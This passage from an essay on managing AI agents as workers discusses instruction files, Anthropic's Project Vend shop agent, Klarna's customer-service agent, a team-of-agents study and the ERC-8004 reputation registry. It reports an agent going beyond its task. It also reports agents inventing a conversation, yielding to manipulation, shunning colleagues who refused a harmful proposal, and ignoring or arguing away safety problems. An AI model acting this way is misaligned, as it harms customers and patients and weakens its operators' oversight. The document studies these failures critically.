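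This reply to the category error depends on how well the files work, and tests on coding tasks are discouraging. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents with and without such files on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written their own. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Files the agents wrote themselves lowered it slightly and raised costs by more than 20%. The agents followed the instructions, but this rarely changed whether they solved a task.

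Khatri found similar results. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. The study was small and would have missed even a 30-point difference almost half the time, but its examples suggest why files help so little. In one task, the agent was supposed to write code that renewed a login token before it expired. It had the facts it needed but chose the wrong design, writing code that tried again after a failure.

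Files did appear to change how an agent worked when they contained something it could not easily guess. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner, though this comparison covered only five tasks.

Written guidance did much better in the Digital Apprentice pilot than in the coding studies, with scores rising from 0.717 to 0.957. But the pilot's scorer gave credit for matching the expert's method and style, which the guidance described, while the coding studies measured whether the software worked. Together, the results suggest that an operator can use written guidance to teach an agent the operator's preferences and local facts, but not much skill. One added line can stop the accounting firm's agent from charging charities a late fee. If the agent misjudges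 which clients need a gentler letter, the firm may have to wait for a better model or keep that work at L1.

Pan also advises keeping test cases and redesigning tools. Neither depends on the agent reading anything, so these results do not count against that advice. Test cases don't make the agent better either, but the operator can use them to detect when a new version is worse.

Treating an agent as an employee may also affect the people who check its work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had 813 managers look for errors in identical documents attributed to an AI tool, an "AI employee" named ALEX-3 or a human employee. The label made no significant difference overall. But among managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their organizational charts, the "AI employee" label lowered accuracy in finding errors by 16% compared with the "AI tool"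 label. These managers also asked for additional review more often and held themselves less responsible for the documents.

The draft is preliminary, and its result needs to be replicated because it appeared in one subgroup, with no overall effect. Still, it is a reason to be careful about Fuller's suggestion to name each agent. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one company calls its agent Kevin, and that people there ask why Kevin made a mistake, though humans deployed it and remain responsible for it. If the label makes reviewers miss more errors, the agent's correction rate will fall, and it may be promoted because of its name.

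## Anthropic's shop agent and Klarna's customer service: supervision and reassignment

When an agent does part of its job badly, its operator can put a supervisor over it or reassign that part. Anthropic tried both with Claudius, an agent that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, gave most of its customer service chats to an AI agent in 2024 and announced a year later that it would hire people again.

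### The first month of the shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how the company's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model ran a shop for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with its customers, who were Anthropic's employees. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, filled the fridge and, without the agent knowing, also acted as its wholesaler.

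Claudius lost money. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, but it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The worst loss began when an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and offered them for less than it had paid.

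Claudius also gave discounts to people who pressed for them. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It could have recorded the decision with its note-keeping tool, but Anthropic found that it did not reliably learn from its mistakes.

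On March 31, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon employee. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. An operator could plan for the discounts because they kept happening, but nobody could have planned for this episode, and Anthropic never established its cause.

The agent quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused to order harmful items. Its worst recurring faults were in pricing and bargaining, and an operator can take those tasks away from an agent without closing the shop.

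### New tools, fixed procedures and a manager

In December, a second Anthropic report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), described the changes Anthropic and Andon Labs had made. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could collect payment before ordering, but a person still had to make the purchases.

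Claudius also got two AI colleagues. "Seymour Cash", its chief executive, set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. "Clothius" designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other custom goods. Over the following months, loss-making weeks became rare, and the business opened machines in New York and London.

Anthropic ranks fixed procedures among the most effective changes. Once Claudius had to look up the price and delivery time of a new product before answering a request, it quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. The company also considers Clothius a success, partly because splitting the work let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. Better instructions helped reduce unwise discounts.

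The manager was a disappointment, and Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of it. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half after it arrived, but it approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole price of an item rather than part of it.

Anthropic's explanation is that both agents ran on the same model and so shared many weaknesses. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The models that reviewed the television agent's day had the same trouble and endorsed the offer it should not have made.

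The manager also made avoidable mistakes. In one message it put the shop's revenue at $2,649.20, its target at $15,000 and the gap between them at $12,287.25. The correct gap was $12,350.80, which a spreadsheet would have calculated reliably.

Anthropic made several changes over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. The models improved, and the customers got tired of haggling. Running the old model under the new procedures for a month would have separated the effect of the procedures from that of the better model. The conclusion about procedures is still plausible, because they directly addressed the habit that had caused the biggest loss.

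The agent also improved much more with honest customers than with dishonest ones. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try to trick the agent in their newsroom, and the reporters quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

### A larger shop and a café

Andon Labs moved on to bigger businesses in 2026. In April it opened a store in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. It gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but also mishandled their schedules and placed large orders that the store didn't need. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely.

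At the company's café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to the account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

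These anecdotes come from the first weeks of two experiments, but they illustrate a weakness of informal supervision. The baristas knew at once that the eggs were a mistake, but they found out about them only after Mona had ordered them. If the ordering software had required a barista to confirm every new ingredient, a barista would have prevented the purchase.

Andon Labs kept one responsibility away from its agents. Fortune (2026) reports that the company employs the store's two full-time workers and guarantees their pay, so they cannot lose their wages because of a bad decision by Luna.

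### What Klarna's numbers measure

On February 27, 2024, Klarna announced that its new customer service agent, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. The announcement, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, equated this with the work of 700 full-time employees. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human staff, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Fortune (2024) noted that the company expected a $40 million financial benefit and was reportedly considering a stock market listing, which gave it a reason to impress investors.

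The figure of 700 employees is an estimate that depends on how much of an employee's time each conversation would have taken, so counting conversations is not enough to check it. If each of the 2.3 million conversations had taken an employee 11 minutes, they would have filled about 420,000 hours, or the working month of more than 2,600 people. The figure of 700 implies only about three minutes of an employee's time per conversation. That could be right if employees handle several chats at once, or if the 11 minutes included waiting.

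The comparisons with human staff are also weaker than they look. If the agent got the easier requests, it should have been faster than staff who had previously handled every request, and matching their customer satisfaction would be a modest result. Fewer repeat inquiries could mean that the agent solved more problems or that more customers gave up.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had gone "too far" in automating customer service and said it would resume hiring people, according to Contrary Research. Klarna added people but kept the agent in use. On an earnings call that November, Siemiatkowski said the agent was doing the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved around $60 million, as CXM (2025) reported. By the company's own estimate, the agent's workload had grown by more than a fifth.

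HubSpot, which sells customer service software, describes the division of work as straightforward requests for the agent and more complex ones for people. This division is sensible, but none of Klarna's figures is an error rate for a particular type of request, and an operator needs those rates to decide which requests count as straightforward. In November 2026 Klarna announced a separate AI assistant that shops on a customer's behalf (Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026)).

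### Where an agent's work can go

When an agent does some of its work badly, an operator can reassign that work to a person, another model, a narrower agent or an ordinary program. The shop used all four. A person made the purchases, Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7, Clothius took over the custom goods, and the inventory software tracked costs that Claudius had failed to look up.

An ordinary program works best when someone can write down the complete rule. A program that blocks any sale below cost would have prevented the loss on the cubes, no matter what the customer said. A narrower agent suits work that needs judgment and benefits from its own tools and instructions. People are best for cases that are rare, serious if they go wrong, or unlike anything the agent has handled.

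Reassigning work is much easier with software than with employees. Unlike a federal agency with a weak manager, an operator doesn't have to find Claudius another position. The operator can move a single type of request in an afternoon and reverse the change the next day. It can also give the same hundred requests to two models and compare the answers, something few companies would do with two employees. The main task is testing the new model or agent, because it starts without a record in that job.

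### A rule for routing requests

Suppose that a payments company has to decide which requests go to its agent and which to a person. The agent should take a type of request if its extra errors cost less than the company saves by not paying a person:

(agent's error rate − person's error rate) × cost of an error < cost of a person − cost of the agent

In this invented example, the agent costs $0.20 per request and a person costs $5. The last two columns show the handling cost plus the expected cost of errors.

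| Request | Cost of an error | Agent's error rate | Person's error rate | Total with agent | Total with person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a payment date | $15 | 3% | 1% | $0.65 | $5.15 |
| Find a missing refund | $60 | 6% | 2% | $3.80 | $6.20 |
| Report a stolen account | $500 | 10% | 4% | $50.20 | $25.00 |

The agent makes more mistakes than a person on all three types, but it should still handle the first two. The company should send stolen accounts to people, because mistakes there are so expensive that an error rate six percentage points higher outweighs the savings on labor. The company can use published tests of agents to estimate likely error rates, but it has to measure its own.

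It could also have a person check the agent's answer, say for $2. For stolen accounts, this would be cheaper than giving the case to a person only if the checker caught more than about 54% of the agent's errors. A careful reviewer might manage that. The testers who approved Claude Code's commands one by one caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones. At that rate, each checked case would cost about $45, nearly as much as letting the agent work unchecked.

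### Hidden hard cases and lost practice

The rule works only if the company can recognize a hard case before the agent answers it. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 missing refunds involve a shop that has gone bankrupt. The agent gets 41 of these wrong, but only 19 of the other 950. Its overall error rate is still 6%, so according to the table it should handle all 1,000, at a total cost of $3,800. If people took the 50 bankruptcy cases and got 10% of them wrong, the total would fall to $1,880.

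An ordinary program could pick out these cases if the company had a list of bankrupt shops. But other cases are hard because the customer leaves out an important fact or the request only looks routine. The agent can escalate a case only if it notices the difficulty, and language models often misjudge how likely they are to be right. Asking a second copy of the same model to sort the requests may not help much, for the same reason that Seymour Cash did not help much with Claudius.

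The people who take the hard cases may also get worse at them. New employees usually learn on easy requests, and if an agent takes all of those, they have to start with hard ones such as stolen accounts. Each case a person handles also costs more, because the remaining cases take longer, so the $5 in the table would soon be out of date. And if an agent that handles two-thirds of all chats breaks down, the number of chats that need a person triples. Waymo's remote supervisors faced a similar rush when the traffic lights failed in San Francisco.

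None of Klarna's published figures measures such a loss of skill. But Parameter reports that AI and normal departures helped cut the company's workforce by 40%, and that up to 20% of its employees leave in a year. At 20% a year, a company that replaced nobody would shrink by 40% in a little over two years without dismissing anyone. This would save money easily, but the company would not choose which experience it lost.

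The company could help with both problems by sending a random 5% of requests about missing refunds to staff and having the agent draft answers to the same requests without sending them. Comparing the answers would uncover types of request that the agent handles badly, and the staff would stay in practice. Based on the figures in the table, this would cost an extra $130 per 1,000 requests, including the agent's drafts, plus the time to compare the answers.

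### Why teams of agents checked less

Dividing work among narrower agents can create a fault that none of them has alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. On average, the teams did better than the single agents at the business goals but worse at following the developer's ethical guidelines. When some agents in a simulated consulting firm refused to work on a harmful proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on with it.

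Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*. In their main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the 28 sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, since catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and meeting the cost limit.

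In some runs, a single agent wrote the whole program. In others, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the single agent's program caught about 17 more of the 28 sepsis cases than the team's, a difference of about 60 percentage points.

The researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real patient data, noticed that it was missing sick patients and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did each of these less often than single agents. Each coder tested its own part, but none was responsible for running the whole program. Agents that noticed the problem sometimes ignored it, argued that it did not need fixing or left it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens in groups of people.

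Across the five models tested, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the gap shrank to 4 points. This is good evidence for their explanation but not proof, because they did not assign those behaviors at random. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

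Operators usually want a coder to keep to its own part of the work. The agent at PocketOS caused its disaster by going beyond its task. But when every agent stays within its limits, the operator has to make sure someone is responsible for the finished product.

### What a safety lead changed

Naming a safety lead was the most effective single change. The manager told one of the eight coders that it was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file to fix a problem. The researchers also tried adding a written safety specification, which the manager shared with all the coders. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team.

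| Model | Single agent | Team with safety lead | Team with lead and specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +60 | +79 | +84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +36 | +23 | +29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +35 | +38 | +36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | +16 | +19 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +5 | −1 | +11 |

Among the three models with a large gap, the lead closed it completely for two and closed about two-thirds of it for Opus 4.7. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably work, and neither did having agents review each other's code, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The specification did not lead to more testing, but it seems to have helped, probably by making the coders more cautious in their own parts.

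The safety lead ran on the same model as its colleagues, as Seymour Cash did, but was far more useful. This is probably because the teams had skipped a check that the model would have made when working alone, so asking one agent to make it was enough. Claudius and Seymour Cash did discuss discounts and refunds, but both were too eager to please. A supervisor that runs on the same model as the other agents can do work they have skipped, but it is poor at judging mistakes it would make itself.

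The sepsis score rewards only caution. A program that treated everybody would catch every case, at $4,000 per patient, so the Mythos Preview lead's 19-point advantage over a single agent was not necessarily an improvement. The researchers wanted teams to match a single agent's choices, which they assumed were sound.

Results were also less clear on a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, though it had the largest on the sepsis task. Giving teams both a lead and a specification brought most of them close to the single agent, but the Opus 4.6 team remained 8 points behind, and skipped checks explained less of the difference. All five models came from Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. An operator should therefore test its own team on the work it plans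 to assign.

The lead agent also needs wide permissions, since it has to be able to change the other agents' files, so the operator should confine it to the test version.

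## Public track records for agents: the ERC-8004 registry

An operator that gives work to another company's agent has no results of its own to judge it by, so it has to rely on other people's results, which a public track record could supply. Police departments in Florida have long had access to such records for their applicants, but some still hire officers whom other departments have fired.

### Fired police officers in Florida

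*The Wandering Officer* (Grunwald and Rappaport, 2020) used a state database to follow about 98,000 full-time officers at almost 500 agencies from 1988 to 2016. In an average year, about 1,100 of the officers at work, or 3%, had previously been fired by another agency.

Departments did take a recent firing into account. Only 17% of officers whose last employer had fired them found another full-time police job in the state, compared with 39% of departing officers who had no firing on their record. The effect disappeared for officers who had left another job voluntarily since their firing, 43% of whom found new work.

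Officers who had been fired before were more likely to be fired by their new employers. New employers fired 18.4% of officers whose last employer had fired them, compared with 8.7% of experienced officers with a clean record and 10.5% of new recruits. For officers whose firing was further back, the figure was 14.7%. The gap remained large when each fired officer was compared with others who started work within 50 miles and 90 days.

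Grunwald and Rappaport could not see exactly what each officer had done. New employers may also have watched these officers more closely, though the researchers doubt this explains the whole difference. The firing record was more useful for comparing groups than for judging one applicant, since about four in five of the recently fired officers were not fired from their next job.

Lack of information is a weak explanation for the hiring, because Florida requires departments to investigate an applicant's previous jobs. The study suggests other reasons. A trained officer can start sooner than a recruit, and the department doesn't have to pay for the police academy. Some chiefs believe in second chances, and a department often doesn't pay when one of its officers injures somebody. Elsewhere, the records had gaps. Georgia withdrew 562 officers' certificates in 2015 and reported none of them to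 the national index.

A public record of agents' work can fail in the same ways. An agent can also escape its record by returning under a new identity, which a police officer can seldom do.

### From registration to a rating

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, August 2025) proposes a public registry where agents and customers who have never dealt with each other can find and assess each other. The registry runs on blockchains, which are shared lists of entries that many computers keep in identical copies. Anyone can add a permanent entry for a small fee. People use a blockchain through addresses, which work like account numbers, and one person can create any number of them without giving a name.

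For example, a company whose agent translates contracts can send a request to the identity registry, which gives the agent the next free number and records the company's address as the number's owner. The number comes with a link to a file that describes the agent, its services and how other programs can reach them. The company can leave the link empty or change the file at any time. It can also transfer the number to a new owner, according to Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, a later version of the specification.

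A law office finds the agent, has it translate a lease and pays the company. The law office then posts a rating in the reputation registry. The rating consists of a number, up to two labels for what the number measures, such as "quality", and an optional link to a file with more detail, which can include proof of payment. The registry rejects ratings from the agent's owner and anyone the owner has authorized to manage the agent, but it doesn't check whether the law office ever hired the agent.

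If the law office changes its mind, it can withdraw the rating, which stays visible but no longer counts toward the average. Anybody can attach a reply, and the company might use one to show that it gave a refund. The next customer can look up the agent's average under one label, counting only the raters she selects.

The third part, the validation registry, is for independent checks of particular jobs. The company could ask a validator to translate the lease again and report whether the two versions agree, perhaps with the validator's own money at stake. Nobody had put the registry into operation on the main networks by mid-May 2026, so customers had only the ratings.

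### 173,473 registrations

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every identity and reputation entry on three blockchains, from the registry's launch in January and February 2026 to May 13. It was the first study to cover more than one blockchain.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid registration file | 29% | 83% | 27% |
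| Valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Together, the 3%, 4% and 15% amount to roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of all registrations. The count includes any service that a valid file declares, whether or not the service responds, so the number of working agents is probably lower. The study's summary nevertheless describes these services as "live".

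An empty registration may have an honest explanation. Some owners reserve a number before their agent is ready, although most of those who added a file later did so within a day. Platforms also register agents in bulk for their users. An account linked to one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 to different addresses. On Ethereum, 446 bulk requests created 48% of all registered agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, cites a separate study that also found many registrations and little activity.

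The ratings on Base are harder to explain. Only about 7,600 agents there had a valid file that listed a service, yet 28,592 had ratings. At least 70% of the rated agents therefore had no valid file that a customer could have used to find a service.

### Why the average rating means little

Xiong and colleagues tested the ratings against four conditions, and the registry failed all of them. The conditions were that the numbers measure the same thing, a few dishonest raters cannot control the result, each rating comes from a real job, and cheating costs more than it earns.

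Raters can use whatever scale they like, so an average of their scores can be misleading. On Base, several hundred entries gave an agent's revenue in dollars, and an average that included them would mix income with quality. Selecting entries with one label doesn't always solve the problem. On Ethereum, some raters who used the label "review" scored out of 5 and others out of 100, so an agent with a perfect 5 from one customer and 90 from another would average 47.5.

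The registry also accepts absurdly large numbers. To move an agent's average from m to a target τ when it already has n ratings, an attacker needs only one rating of this size:

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent that attack, but an owner could still raise an agent's average more slowly by posting perfect ratings from new addresses. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten perfect ones to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that they would need far fewer, and for the typical agent in the study's calculation, one was enough. Using the median instead of the average would help, because an attacker would then have to control about half of the ratings.

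On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Customers may not have bothered to attach either, so the researchers also checked whether raters on Base had ever made the kind of payment that agents commonly accept there. About 94% had not, and they had posted 95% of the ratings. Some may have paid another way or used a free service, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them did.

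Posting a rating cost about a quarter of a cent on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum. The typical agent on Base with any traceable income had received $0.70 in total, about 259 times the cost of posting a false rating there. The researchers take this as a sign that false ratings are profitable. The low income also shows that most customers had little at risk, though the figure leaves out payments made through an intermediary. The study did not examine whether anyone lost money by trusting a false rating.

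The registry's designers warned that false raters could distort the plain average, and they expected other companies to build better scores from the public entries. A few have started, including Helixa, which ignores the average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. But a better formula still has to use the same entries, and nearly all of them lack evidence that a job took place.

### False raters

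In a Sybil attack, someone creates many identities to outvote honest people. To look for such attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced which address had first sent money to each rater's address. They flagged raters whose money came from a common source and removed those raters' scores.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings they posted | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
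| Rated agents with no ratings left | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

These percentages may be too high, because two strangers who buy their first coins from the same exchange might look connected. The behavior of the largest groups is harder to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, one address had funded 20 raters who posted 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the total there. On Base, one operator had funded 80 addresses that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those addresses were never active again.

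Among agents that still had some ratings after the removal, the ratings flagged as false had raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The group of 20 raters on BNB Smart Chain mostly gave scores of 70, which would be an odd way to promote an agent. They may have wanted to make the agents look busy, but the study does not establish a motive.

No formula can solve this problem by looking only at the pattern of ratings. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites a 2005 proof of this by Cheng and Friedman. An attacker could copy the entire network of raters and agents under false names, putting himself in the place of the most respected agent. The copy has the same pattern as the original, so a formula that treats all names alike must give him the same high score. A customer therefore needs outside information, such as a rater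 she already trusts or a verified legal identity.

Proof of payment does not guarantee that a rating is genuine. The translation company could pay its own agent $50 from another address, post a perfect rating and keep the $50, losing only the transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a payment or task, limiting the total influence of raters who share a source of money, and making raters put down a deposit that they could lose after a dispute. They did not test these rules, and a determined attacker would try to hide the shared source of money.

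### Starting again under a new name

An operator whose agent gets bad ratings can register it again and start again with no ratings. Hu and colleagues cite a 2001 result by Friedman and Resnick about pseudonyms that people can replace at will. If newcomers can enter freely, no stable arrangement does better than making them "pay dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have earned trust.

Suppose an agent could gain $40 by taking payment for a large job and never delivering. If customers treat newcomers as well as everybody else, its operator can do this repeatedly, using a new name each time. To make this unprofitable, a new name has to be worth at least $40 less than an established one. Customers could achieve this by paying newcomers $2 less for each of their first 20 jobs. An operator that cheats and starts again would then lose the $40 it gained over its next 20 jobs.

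But an honest newcomer also loses $40. A refundable deposit would be fairer. If the operator put down $40 and got it back after 20 good jobs, cheating would be just as unprofitable, but an honest newcomer would lose only the temporary use of the money. However, someone would have to decide which jobs were good, and ERC-8004 doesn't assign anyone to do that.

An operator can also get a good reputation without earning it. ERC-8004 attaches ratings to an agent's number, which its owner can transfer. A company that is closing its translation service could sell its spotless record to somebody who has never translated anything. Someone who buys a restaurant for its good name usually gets the staff and recipes too, but the buyer of an agent's number may get nothing else. The registry erases the payment address when the number changes hands, and a careful customer can see the transfer, but the old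 ratings remain.

### Leaving out the failures

A blockchain protects against ordinary deletion because nobody can remove an entry. A report could still be missing, like the one from Georgia, because customers don't have to post their complaints and an operator can offer a refund to a customer who withdraws one. The blockchain also stores only a link to the file with the details, and a file on an ordinary website can disappear.

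Early versions of the specification also made omission easier, because an agent had to authorize a customer before the customer could rate it. This kept out strangers, but an owner could refuse to authorize anyone likely to complain. The current version lets anyone rate, which protects unhappy customers but also admits the 80 addresses on Base. A better rule would automatically give every paying customer the right to rate.

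Even that would not stop an operator from running the same agent under several names and advertising only the one that happens to have the best record. An agent that gets 5% of its jobs wrong has a 36% chance of completing 20 without a mistake (0.95²⁰). If the operator starts ten names and gives each 20 jobs, on average three or four will have perfect records, and the operator can drop the rest. Every entry in the remaining records is true, but a customer who sees only those will think the agent is better than it is. To judge it accurately, she would need to know every name the operator has used.

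### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Even if all of an agent's ratings are honest and complete, they describe the agent as it was when it did the work, and its developer may have changed it since.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users excessively, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling back to an earlier version on April 28. The model was called GPT-4o throughout. Even an accurate record of its conduct up to April 24 would have been a poor guide to its behavior over the next few days, until the earlier version returned.

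User ratings were also part of the cause. OpenAI later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses to the model's training, and that this may have weakened the influences that had limited flattery. A small trial with users had looked favorable. People may rate an agent highly because it agrees with them, so a public record of ratings can reward agreeableness even if every rater is honest.

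Hu and colleagues argue that reputation cannot work for agents like these, because an owner can replace an agent's model, instructions, tools or memory without changing its name. They compare scoring such an agent to giving one credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, who may act as a different person from one meeting to the next. They also doubt that a bad reputation matters to an agent, which may not remember being punished. They would rather limit and monitor agents' actions in real time.

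They are right about the danger of an unchanged name, but their conclusion goes too far. A track record can predict an agent's results without giving the agent any reason to behave. The prediction requires only that the agent's configuration and work stay similar, and an operator can keep a configuration fixed for months, which nobody can do with a person. The record can also give the company behind the agent a reason to behave, because the company remembers its losses and can't easily change its legal identity.

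*Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes that an agent's identity should include its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behavior. ERC-8004 does not require the operator's legal name or the model version. If agents had to declare both, customers could link an abandoned name to the one that replaced it and see when the model changed. They would need the exact version, since the name "GPT-4o" did not change with the April update. Customers could rely on these declarations only if the operator were honest or somebody checked them.

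### Discounting a record after an upgrade

Once customers know that an agent has changed, they have to decide how much of its record still counts. Take the translation agent again, and suppose that it has completed 500 contracts without an error. To find the highest error rate p that is reasonably compatible with this record, set the chance of 500 faultless jobs at 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 0.6%, so a customer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is lower. The company then switches the agent to a new model. If the customer judges that only a fifth of the old evidence still applies, the record counts as 100 jobs without an error, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 3%. The new version may be more reliable, but the customer has less evidence of its reliability. It would need another 400 jobs without an error to bring the limit back to 0.6%.

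The choice of a fifth is a judgment, and a single figure can hide differences between tasks. If the company replaced only the model that translates German, the record for Spanish contracts still applies in full, but the record for German ones may be almost useless. The company can reduce the guesswork by running the new version on old contracts, as Doctronic could do with its old prescription cases.

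A customer should discount an agent's record when its configuration changes. Reducing the weight of old jobs by age is a poor substitute, though it suits people, who tend to change gradually. In Chiu and colleagues' simulated freelance market, each new job cuts the weight of earlier ones to 85%, so even an endless record never counts for more than about seven jobs (1 ÷ 0.15). This rule would throw away nearly all the evidence about an agent that had not changed. If an agent changed overnight, the old version's results would still make up 85% of the score after the new version's first job.

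### Whose record should it be?

A customer could look up the record of the model, its developer, the operator or the particular deployment. These records predict different things.

| Record of | Best at predicting | Who can see the evidence | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Faults that every copy shares | Mainly the developer, and outsiders who test it | Low for published totals, but someone must collect results from many customers |
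| Developer | How well it tests, discloses and repairs | Partly the public, and more fully regulators | Low, since it concerns a company's conduct |
| Operator | Whether anybody supervises the agent and puts mistakes right | The operator and its customers | Higher if the operator is a private person |
| Single deployment | Results on similar work with the same configuration | The operator and that deployment's customers | High, because entries can reveal who used it and for what |

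A model's rare faults show up only in its combined record across many deployments. If 1,000 deployments of one model each complete 500 tasks without a serious failure, their combined record shows that the failure rate is below about 1 in 167,000, while one deployment's record shows only that it is below about 1 in 167. The combined figure assumes that the deployments are similar, and often they aren't. For example, PocketOS could not have learned about the forgotten token in its files from Claude Opus 4.6's results at other companies.

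A developer's track record still applies after a model is upgraded, but it is an imprecise guide to how any one model will behave. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, for example, behaved very differently in UK AISI's simulated exercises. The record is more useful for judging how a developer will respond when something goes wrong. OpenAI started withdrawing its GPT-4o update within three days, while Cruise allegedly hid the worst part of a crash from its regulator.

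An operator's record affects incentives most, because the operator usually chooses the permissions and loses business if customers leave. It also stops an operator from escaping a bad deployment's history by renaming the deployment. But one operator may run a careful translation agent and a careless booking agent, and a single score for both would mislead the customers of each.

The deployment's own record is the most relevant to the customer's question but contains the least evidence, so she can start with the model's record and let the deployment's results gradually replace it. If deployments of a model typically fail on 2% of tasks, she might treat this as equivalent to one failure in 50 tasks. After 200 faultless tasks by the translation agent, her estimate falls to 1 in 250, or 0.4%. If the agent instead fails on ten of the 200, her estimate rises to 11 in 250, or 4.4%. After an upgrade,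 she can give the 200 tasks less weight and rely more on the new model's record.

More detailed records also reveal more about the customer. Each ERC-8004 rating permanently shows the rater's address, the agent and the time, and proof of payment can expose the amount. The address doesn't name its owner, but anyone who links one payment to a law office can attribute every other entry from that address to the office too. A competitor might learn that the office started using an agent for patent searches in March. Customers are therefore less willing to post ratings with the evidence that would make them more believable.

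An intermediary could check the payments privately and publish only totals for a given version, such as 212 paying customers and three serious failures. Customers would then have to trust the intermediary, which ERC-8004 is designed to make unnecessary. Many people already trust eBay in this way, since the company knows who bought what. Hu and colleagues note that eBay sellers with strong histories can charge more.

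## Certificates and examinations for agents

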